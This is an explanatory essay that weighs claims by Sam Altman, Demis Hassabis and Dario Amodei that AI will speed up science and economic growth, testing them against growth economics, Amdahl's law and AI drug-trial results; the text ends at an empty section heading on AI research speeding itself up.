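# What AI company leaders claim about AI speeding up science and economic growth

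## What do Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis claim, and what growth would that imply?

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now leads Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three have a commercial reason to expect a great deal from AI, because their companies sell the use of their models and need enormous sums for data centres. Each has said that AI will greatly speed up science. Amodei argues this at greatest length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

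GDP growth is the yearly rise in an economy's total output after inflation. In the United States it has averaged about 2% in recent decades. Growth economists care about researchers because they trace most of the long-run rise in living standards to new ideas, which everybody can use at once. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This kind of loop produces explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. The economist Michael Kremer found in a 1993 paper that, through most of human history, the world's population grew faster as it got larger. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI researchers might restore the loop, because more output would buy more chips, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output.

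People often treat three separate claims as one. Faster science means more discoveries a year in fields such as biology or physics. Faster AI research means AI systems help build better AI systems sooner. Faster GDP growth means the economy's output of everything people pay for, from houses to haircuts, rises more quickly. Any of these can happen without the others. A company could automate its own programming without curing any disease, and a proof in pure mathematics adds almost nothing to GDP in the year someone finds it.

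### Altman: from "Moore's Law for Everything" to "GDP may go down"

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed that AI could make the rest of the economy follow a version of Moore's law, the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of the supply chain, so goods would get cheaper at every stage if machines did the work. His example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, with solar power and materials from the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall too if other robots made them. He asked readers to imagine decades in which everything, including housing and education, "became half as expensive every two years". Since the new wealth would go mostly to owners, he proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value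 of large companies and private land, with the proceeds shared among all adult citizens.

A price that halves every two years falls by 29% a year. The same money then buys 41% more each year, and 32 times as much after a decade. If total spending stayed the same, GDP would grow by 41% a year. At 2% annual growth, output takes 35 years to double and grows by 22% in a decade. At 10%, the lowest double-digit rate, output is 2.6 times as large after a decade.

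Altman may not have meant the slogan this literally. In the transcript of a seminar, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he looks forward to "twice as much of the things we value every two years". The economist Anton Korinek, who was hosting, restated this as an economy that doubles every two years, and Altman did not object. But Altman had started from a narrower idea, a halving in the cost of intelligence, and cheaper intelligence does not by itself make land or concrete cheap.

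William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, did not take the slogan literally. Korinek had asked him about Baumol's cost disease, in which services that still need as much labour as ever become more expensive relative to everything else. Gale gave the example of a haircut, which takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. He thought Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half the economy. Even that would mean productivity growth of about 19% a year in that half and, if the other half did not grow, roughly 9% overall at first. Altman told the seminar to take his technological predictions seriously but called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

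"Moore's Law for Everything", Altman's 2021 essay, assumes much slower growth than its title suggests. To estimate the payout from his tax, Altman assumed that the value of American companies would at least double in ten years, as it had on average over the past century, and that the value of land would roughly double too, which is growth of about 7% a year. On those assumptions, each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. The estimate didn't include faster growth from AI, which Altman said could make the payout higher.

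His dated predictions in that essay concern software, and they have held up well. He wrote that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and they were doing both before the March 2026 deadline. Within ten years, he wrote, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. AI companions already exist, and the deadline for assembly-line work is 2031. He predicted new scientific discoveries in the decades after that, but AI systems were already settling long-open mathematical problems in 2026. But American consumer prices have risen by more than a fifth since the essay appeared, whereas the slogan's schedule would have cut them by about 86%. The halving has plainly not begun, though this does not refute Altman, because he gave no starting date for it.

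In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though he said it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is 5.5 years and 5,000 is just under 14, which gives a window from early 2030 to 2038. VentureBeat quoted Altman listing benefits that included fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics, but he attached no growth rate to any of them.

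Altman's *Reflections* (2025) is more specific. In January of that year, he wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He was right about programmers. In October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described the average Silicon Valley programmer's working day as "extremely different" from what it had been in January. The wider change in company output came more slowly than he expected. In an August 2026 interview, reported in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected a quick upheaval in the software industry and had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He counted himself among the slow adopters because he still copied and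 pasted text and kept his own to-do lists, though an AI agent could do this for him.

*Three Observations*, from February 2025, gives Altman's reasons for expecting investment in AI to keep paying off. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. He also wrote that the cost of using AI of a given quality falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponential[ly]", faster than the cost of getting there. He gave figures for the falling price but none for the rising value. His economic case depends on the claim about value, because if value rose more slowly than cost, each new round of spending would return less than the one before.

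He also dropped the word "everything" from the 2021 slogan. He now wrote that many goods would become far cheaper, but that luxury goods and land might rise in price even more dramatically, and that some industries would change very little. He expected science to speed up a great deal, and thought this effect might surpass all the others. By 2035, he wrote, anyone should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone alive in 2025 had combined.

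*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published in June, predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that work out "novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. Mathematical results in 2026 bore out the first prediction, which had still looked uncertain in October 2025, when Altman saw only "tiny glimmers" of new science in GPT-5 and thought its successor might do it properly. The robots may arrive later than he predicted. In July 2026 he said their equivalent of the ChatGPT moment was two to three years away, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, though some robots could meet the looser 2025 wording before then. In 2022 Altman had said that AI seemed to be reaching creative work first and physical work last, the reverse of what people used to expect. That order matters for GDP because houses, food and medicines all need physical work.

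In the same essay, Altman mentions a much larger speedup, "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", but only as a conditional. The surrounding sentences concern AI research, the search for better algorithms and computing hardware. His evidence for science in general was that scientists told OpenAI they were two or three times more productive than before AI. This is hearsay, and a scientist who feels three times as productive has not necessarily made three times as many discoveries.

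By December 2026 the number had grown again. On the 2nd, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be able to "discover new science", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In a podcast released four days later, he said that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). Altman sounds more hesitant as quoted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He found it "hard to have a strong intuition" about models much smarter than people: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". In a longer Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), the interviewer is the first to mention a thousand years of invention in one year.

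He expected big advances in biology and medicine but did not know how much the need for data from the physical world would slow them, and he said experts disagree widely on this. EconoTimes lists two other limits: computing power, which he called the bottleneck, and institutions, which may not absorb discoveries as fast as machines make them. A drug candidate found in weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

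That range doesn't imply a particular growth rate. If each century of scientific progress brought a century of ordinary 2% growth, a century of progress in a single year would raise output sevenfold, and a thousand years of progress would multiply it about 400 million times. Altman doesn't forecast such growth. He told the podcast that AI is "massively deflationary" and that "GDP may go down" while society gets far richer. He had already used the first phrase at a town hall covered in Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*.

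Falling prices alone could not make GDP shrink as economists measure it, since they correct for price changes. If prices fell by 29% in a year and people spent 10% less money, they would still buy 27% more goods, and GDP after inflation would rise by 27%. For GDP to fall while life improved, the gains would have to be in things that statisticians miss, such as free services or, in Altman's own example, never again spending five days ill after a party. Later in the interview, he questioned GDP as a measure. Economists have long made similar complaints, but doubting the measure leaves his forecast very hard to test, since even a shrinking economy would fit what he says in 2026, though in 2022 he could accept one that doubles every two years.

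### Hassabis: AlphaFold as the model case

Hassabis bases his argument on what AlphaFold has already achieved. This DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. That shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, and finding one by experiment could take a researcher years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

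In his talks, Hassabis says predicting protein structures suited AI because the problem had a vast number of possible answers to search through, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data. Experimenters had produced that data by determining well over 100,000 protein structures over half a century. Many questions in biology have no comparable data. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can enormously speed up one well-defined step of research, but weaker evidence about the steps before and after it.

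Hassabis's forecasts go much further. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within a decade or so. He expects "radical abundance", a world in which AI has helped to remove scarcity, and a "golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. He attaches no GDP figure to these claims about science and welfare.

Hassabis came closest to giving a growth rate in August 2025, when he told *The Guardian* that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster. He did not say what would be ten times bigger. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled income per person in a century. The same change at ten times the speed would double income in ten years, which is growth of 7% a year. If the gain were also ten times as large, income would rise elevenfold in those ten years, or 27% a year. If "ten times bigger"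 means ten doublings, growth would be 100% a year. His words fit all three rates, so they don't imply a particular one.

Hassabis is more cautious than Altman about what today's systems can do. Early in 2026 he said they still lacked, among other things, continual learning (learning after training ends), long-term planning and consistency. He also thinks a real AI scientist would have to come up with hypotheses as well as solve problems. He has suggested testing this by giving a system only the physics known shortly before Einstein's general relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. The mathematical results of 2026 mostly answer questions that people had already asked, so they do not settle whether a system could pass this test.

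Medicine offers a more practical test, because Hassabis also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which he founded in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's approach into treatments. In January 2025 he expected its first AI-designed drugs to be in human trials by the end of that year. They were not, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. On that schedule, there could be no results from patients before 2027. Insilico Medicine is further along. Sanders reports that in September 2026 it announced the first dose of rentosertib, a lung drug it created with generative AI, in a 52-week trial of 320 patients. A new drug commonly takes most of a decade to get from its first human dose to approval. Unless trials become much shorter, the medicines meant to end disease by about 2035 would have to enter them within the next two or three years.

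## How does Dario Amodei argue that AI could fit a century of biology into a decade?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this to bring reliable treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also explains why he expects drug trials to become much shorter.

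Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

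In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it clearly didn't exist yet and guessed it was one to three years away. So nobody can check his prediction about biology before the 2030s, but people can already check the reasoning behind it.

### Planes, pilots and five limits

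Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such AI would do. One is that it would solve every problem almost at once and transform the world within days. He answers that building hardware and running experiments take time, however intelligent the AI is. The other is that it would change very little, because real-world data or society would limit progress. He doesn't think this view is crazy, and he names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised it. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner. This is an intuition that the rest of the essay has to support.

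Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to find the truth between the extremes. An air force needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more achieves little, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. He wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task gets done with more or better thinking if all else stays the same. Where these returns are low, something other than intelligence limits the pace.

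Amodei lists five factors that could limit how much AI speeds up science, and calls the list a guess. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems unpredictable for anybody. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has also held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical laws, which set a minimum for the energy that computing needs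 and a maximum for the speed of any signal.

Amodei thinks most of these limits should loosen over time because intelligence can find ways around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy. He treats only physical laws as absolute. This is plausible, but it makes the framework hard to refute, because any speedup counts as support and the lack of one can be explained by saying that intelligence hasn't found a way around the limit yet. Testing the framework requires rates of progress, which Amodei tries hardest to supply for biology.

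### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them through lab robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. Many biologists have long doubted that AI would do much for them, on the grounds that it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool that only analyses data.

Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

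His argument depends heavily on that last step. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of all progress and start to come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before. Biology then moves 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range. A full century of progress would require the routine work to speed up almost as much. Medicines also lag behind the discoveries they use. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, 11 years after researchers showed they could aim CRISPR at any chosen stretch of DNA.

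Amodei argues that more intelligence could bring ten times as many discoveries because a tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. But success also attracts money, good students and equipment, so a second discovery may partly result from the resources the first one brought. The number of biologists has also grown enormously since the 1950s without an obvious matching rise in major discoveries. Amodei can answer that researchers' ability matters more than their number, and that his AI geniuses would be both able and numerous.

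He also argues that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. This was partly because they lacked data. They recognised CRISPR as a defence against viruses only in 2005, by matching pieces of it to known virus DNA. Nobody had read the whole genome of a bacterium before 1995, so even a genius could not have made that comparison in 1990. The delay from 2005 to 2012 fits his argument better, because the main clue was available by then.

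Amodei also argues that ingenuity must have mattered more than money, because successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts. His own examples only partly support this. Sequencing, for example, became a universal tool after governments spent billions on the human genome and companies spent years developing better machines.

He also thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A datacentre can run many independent projects at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result has to wait for it. If each discovery in a series takes a year and depends on the one before, ten of them will still take ten years. For biology, Amodei therefore doubts even the low end of the range that Altman gave in December 2026.

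In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a common bacterium will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to try it. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

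Yet McCarty's remedies are mostly inventions of the kind Amodei wants AI to make. One is to replace the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes. Another is to lower the price of synthetic DNA, which fell 200-fold in 25 years but stopped falling around 2020. The two men largely agree about the obstacles. But McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before they can build the AI models that would transform the field, whereas Amodei expects general-purpose AI to arrive first and then help with both.

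Amodei has since told Patel that he was almost certain AI would master tasks whose results are hard to check, but that any fundamental doubt he had was about those tasks. One of his examples was a scientific discovery like CRISPR, and his biology argument depends on AI making discoveries of that kind.

### Why he thinks trials can be quick

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to show that it is worth taking. A common statistical rule of thumb supports his argument. In a trial that compares two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients per group, while one with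 an effect of 1 needs about 16.

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well and took nine months to approve. If each drug takes about a year, many drugs are in trials at once, and each needs only a few tries, he thinks medicine could be transformed in 5 to 10 years. Better laboratory models or simulations might also reduce the number of tries.

But a large effect doesn't shorten every part of a trial. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly sure that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000, but they can't rule it out, however well the drug works. The vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers would have to wait years for the comparison group to decline. Amodei accepts that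 ageing research faces the same delay, and he notes that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

Patel raised a more basic objection, that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei's plan therefore depends on AI finding drugs that do work, which a faster approval process can't provide. If AI finds them, he expects that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up" with good candidates. He wants regulators to prepare by simplifying rules they designed for weak drugs with serious side effects.

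### Fast in mathematics, slow in medicine

Amodei's framework implies that AI should move fastest in mathematics, because a proof needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved, or made progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

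Theoretical physics looks similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. These were well-defined problems that a physicist could solve on paper. GPT-6 Astra could not have used the same skill to determine which theories in particle physics are true, because that requires accelerator experiments.

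Both results fit the framework, but they also fit a less hopeful explanation. Mathematics needs no experiments, and computers can check its answers quickly, which makes it easier to train AI on. Because mathematics has both advantages, the results there can't show why AI lags in biology. If the cause is slow experiments, the virtual biologist is still a reasonable expectation, but it may come late if the cause is that nobody can quickly tell a good biological idea from a bad one.

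Medicine has moved far more slowly. By July 2025, 117 AI-assisted drug candidates from 63 companies had entered human trials, according to the public tracker *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. The consultancy L.E.K. estimates that 60–70% of the AI-discovered or AI-assisted drugs in development are in Phase 1, 25–30% are in Phase 2 and very few are in Phase 3 (*AI主导设计的创新药何时上市*, *Science and Technology Daily*, 2026). One AI-assisted drug won approval in September 2026, but no regulator has yet approved one that AI designed from start to finish.

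AI-discovered drugs have done better than ordinary ones in Phase 1 trials, though Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether it works. About 70% of all drugs in Phase 1 pass it, compared with 33% in Phase 2 and 25–30% in Phase 3, according to US Food and Drug Administration figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At those rates, about 6% pass all three phases. If every drug passed Phase 1, that share would rise only to 9%, whereas doubling the Phase 2 success rate would raise it to nearly 13%.

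AI hasn't yet improved Phase 2 in this way. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI drugs get stuck at the same stage as ordinary ones. They trace the problem mostly to cell data that is too thin or too messy, which fits two of the limits Amodei names, data and complexity. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told them that the biggest costs come from running large trials. He feared that AI would help with the paperwork but not with the hard parts, such as enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

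This record is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks, because the drugs in late trials come from older and narrower tools. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that could get US approval in early 2027, came from physics-based modelling done around 2016. Insilico's lung drug rentosertib is a better test, since AI chose both the target in the body and the molecule. In its Phase 2a trial, which had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, lung function rose by 98.4 millilitres at the top dose. Its Phase 3 trial follows each patient for a year, and smarter software can't shorten that. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Ray Dogum expects AI to produce better drugs but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases in the next ten years.

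### From a "dream scenario" to 10–20% growth

In 2024, Amodei was less confident about the economy than about science. He wrote that intelligence has obviously high returns in technology, but that the economy involves many constraints from humans and a good deal of intrinsic complexity. He doubted, for example, that an AI could centrally plan a whole economy.

The only growth forecast in the essay is for developing countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and Amodei thought AI advisers might help other governments match that. The natural spread of new technology might add another 10%. He called the combined 20% a "dream scenario" and said it would not happen by default. By his estimate, it would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 per person, to China's level in 5 to 10 years. But it would take about the full ten, since $2,000 growing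 at 20% a year becomes $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and population growth would lower the figure per person.

Amodei gave no growth rate for rich countries. The closest he came was a footnote on American pensions and health care. He had heard that an extra 0.5 or 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would transform their finances, and he thought the gains from AI could be much larger.

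In August 2025, the interviewer John Collison credited Amodei with a figure of 10% growth a year in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that his 2024 essay had suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible". He gave Patel the same range in February and again credited it to the 2024 essay. But that essay gives 10% as a rate East Asia achieved in the past and 20% as a dream for poor countries, whereas Amodei now applies the range to the economy in general. The range is also very wide. After a decade of 20% growth, output would be 6.2 times as large, more than twice what it would be after a decade at 10%.

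He supports the new range with little more than a list of things AI should speed up, including research, manufacturing and supply chains, which he says are "almost guaranteed" to raise growth. He told Patel that he didn't expect the economy to grow as fast as computing power, which was tripling every year. He also worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere, so he doesn't assume that high average growth would benefit most people.

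### AI that builds AI

Amodei's view of AI research has shifted as well. In a 2024 footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it. By January 2026, this feedback loop was one of his main reasons for urgency. He wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Little in the footnote suggested this urgency, though the two statements are technically compatible, because the footnote is about the loop's eventual limits and the later passage is about how soon it starts.

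The speedup he reported to Patel in February was still modest, at perhaps 15–20% overall from coding models, up from about 5% six months earlier. At 20%, a year's work takes ten months. Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done, and asked why no company had pulled ahead if the gains were real. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and that 5% had been too small to affect the race. He expected the speedup to keep growing, perhaps to 25% and then 40%, as Anthropic removed whatever still slowed the loop down. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when some steps of a job get faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time.

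## Would millions of AI researchers speed up new ideas as much as claimed?

Amodei relies on intuition to judge how much faster a country of geniuses in a datacenter would make discoveries. Growth economists have a formula for the same question. Their ideas equation links the rate of new ideas to research input, meaning the effective amount of work, equipment and computing that goes into producing them:

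growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

R is research input, and A is the existing stock of ideas, which economists measure by how productive it makes workers. The constant ν (nu) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much of any extra research is useful. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of new ideas. λ is lower if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how earlier ideas affect the search for later ones. If φ is below 1, the stock's growth rate falls as the stock gets larger, unless research input rises enough to compensate.

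Economists say ideas are getting harder to find. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. One likely reason is that people make the easy discoveries first. Another is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so researchers specialise more narrowly. AI might escape this second problem, because one system can draw on the literature of every field.

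*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) bases its values on Bloom's work. Amodei's company published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. The paper sets λ at 1 and 1−φ at 2.86, and assumes that without AI the stock of ideas grows by 1.67% a year. On these values, if the stock of ideas doubled and research input stayed the same, ideas would grow at only about a seventh of their earlier rate. To keep the growth of ideas steady, research spending has to rise by about 4.8% a year, more than twice as fast as GDP.

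### What ten times the research would achieve

As an illustration, suppose AI suddenly raises research input to m times its normal path and keeps it there. After t years, the stock of ideas is ahead of its normal path by this much, in natural logarithms:

ln[m − (m−1) × e^(−0.0478t)] / 2.86

The 0.0478 is 2.86 times the normal growth rate of 0.0167 (1.67%). Dividing the lead by 0.0167 converts it into years of ordinary progress. With ten times the research, the lead after ten years is 0.52, or 31 years, so the decade brings 41 years of progress in all. With twice the research, the decade brings 17 years of progress.

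Ten times the research achieves so little because its effect fades as the easier ideas are used up. Ideas grow by 16.7% a year at first but by only 3.8% after a decade. However long the extra research continues, it never puts the world more than about 48 years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

These figures measure research input by spending, but a given budget pays for fewer researchers as wages rise. Bloom and his colleagues counted effective researchers, which better suits a question about millions of AI researchers. With their measure, 1−φ is 3.1 and normal growth is 1% a year. Ten times as many researchers would then produce about 50 years of progress in a decade, and twice as many would produce about 18 years.

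Amodei predicted that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, so a tenfold increase in research input would at best reach the bottom of his range. A century of progress in ten years would take between 60 and 190 times the normal research input, depending on the units. Altman's lower figure, a century in one year, would take roughly 700 to 2,400 times the normal input. His upper figure, a thousand years in one, would take about 900 trillion times the normal input, even with the more generous values.

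All these values describe the whole economy, and ideas in biology may be easier or harder to find than average. The ideas equation can account for the ability of Amodei's AI geniuses by counting each one as many researchers, but it provides no way to work out how many.

### Unlimited thinking and limited laboratories

Ten times as many researchers would not amount to ten times the research input if experiments stayed just as slow. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the inputs can produce together.

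Suppose research consists of thinking and physical work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and AI makes thinking unlimited. If the amount of physical work can't change, research speeds up by a factor of at most 1 divided by physical work's share of research. This is Amdahl's law, which Amodei cited to Patel. If physical work is half of research, research can at most double in speed.

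Laboratories might do better than that, because they could use the money they save on thinking to run more experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) and applies the model directly to Amodei's country of geniuses. If thinking used to take half the budget, a laboratory can now do twice as much physical work, and each experiment also achieves twice as much, so research speeds up fourfold. In general, the maximum speedup is the square of the one from Amdahl's law.

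The table combines these limits with the ideas equation, using the values for research spending. The years are again an illustration.

| Physical work's share of research spending | Most that research can speed up if physical work can't expand | Years of progress in ten | Most that research can speed up if the savings pay for more physical work | Years of progress in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 17 | 4 times | 26 |
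| A quarter | 4 times | 26 | 16 times | 50 |
| A tenth | 10 times | 41 | 100 times | 86 |

On these numbers, Amodei's range holds only if physical work makes up no more than about a quarter of research costs and laboratories can expand it freely. Jones assumes that wages and equipment prices stay the same, which is reasonable while research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory wanted more technicians and trial patients at once, both would become more expensive, and the result would fall somewhere between the two limits. Money also can't remove some of Amodei's limiting factors, such as the time a cell takes to divide.

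An elasticity of 0.5 is a fair guess. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how much a team's weaker members hold back its results. They found an elasticity below 1 in every field, and about 0.5 in the typical one. That study compared people, though, so applying it to machines is speculative. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

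Amodei could reply that a computer takes over one task, whereas powerful AI would take over most of them. Jones agrees that the share of tasks taken over is what matters. He assumes that machines of all kinds now do half of research tasks and account for a third of the spending. If they became infinitely good at those tasks but took on no new ones, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people still do, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 80% of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as now to reach the same speedup. If it took over 90%, infinitely good machines would make research 225 times as fast.

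AI therefore has to be able to do most kinds of research work, and being extremely good at a few doesn't help much. Amodei's virtual biologist would meet this condition if robots did the laboratory work. If it directed human assistants instead, their work would still limit its progress. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and possibly modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

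### Why Anthropic's economists find an effect of only 0.6%

Korinek and colleagues also use the ideas equation to estimate how much AI will increase the stock of ideas by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the stock is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. They call this finding surprising.

This follows from their assumption that research gets a fixed share of GDP whether or not AI arrives, so research input rises only as much as GDP does. In the extreme scenario, that is 32% (0.28 in logarithms). If research input stayed that much higher permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but most of that gain would take decades to arrive.

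If research input had risen tenfold in mid-2026 and stayed there, the same equation and values would put the stock of ideas about 36% ahead by the start of 2030. The 0.6% is therefore weak evidence against Amodei, because the model does not include a country of geniuses working specifically on research.

The model also leaves out a feedback loop, because its new ideas make workers more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume a pace of AI progress in each scenario, so any gains from AI improving AI are already part of those assumptions and don't count towards the 0.6%. They say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

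### When AI research speeds itself up

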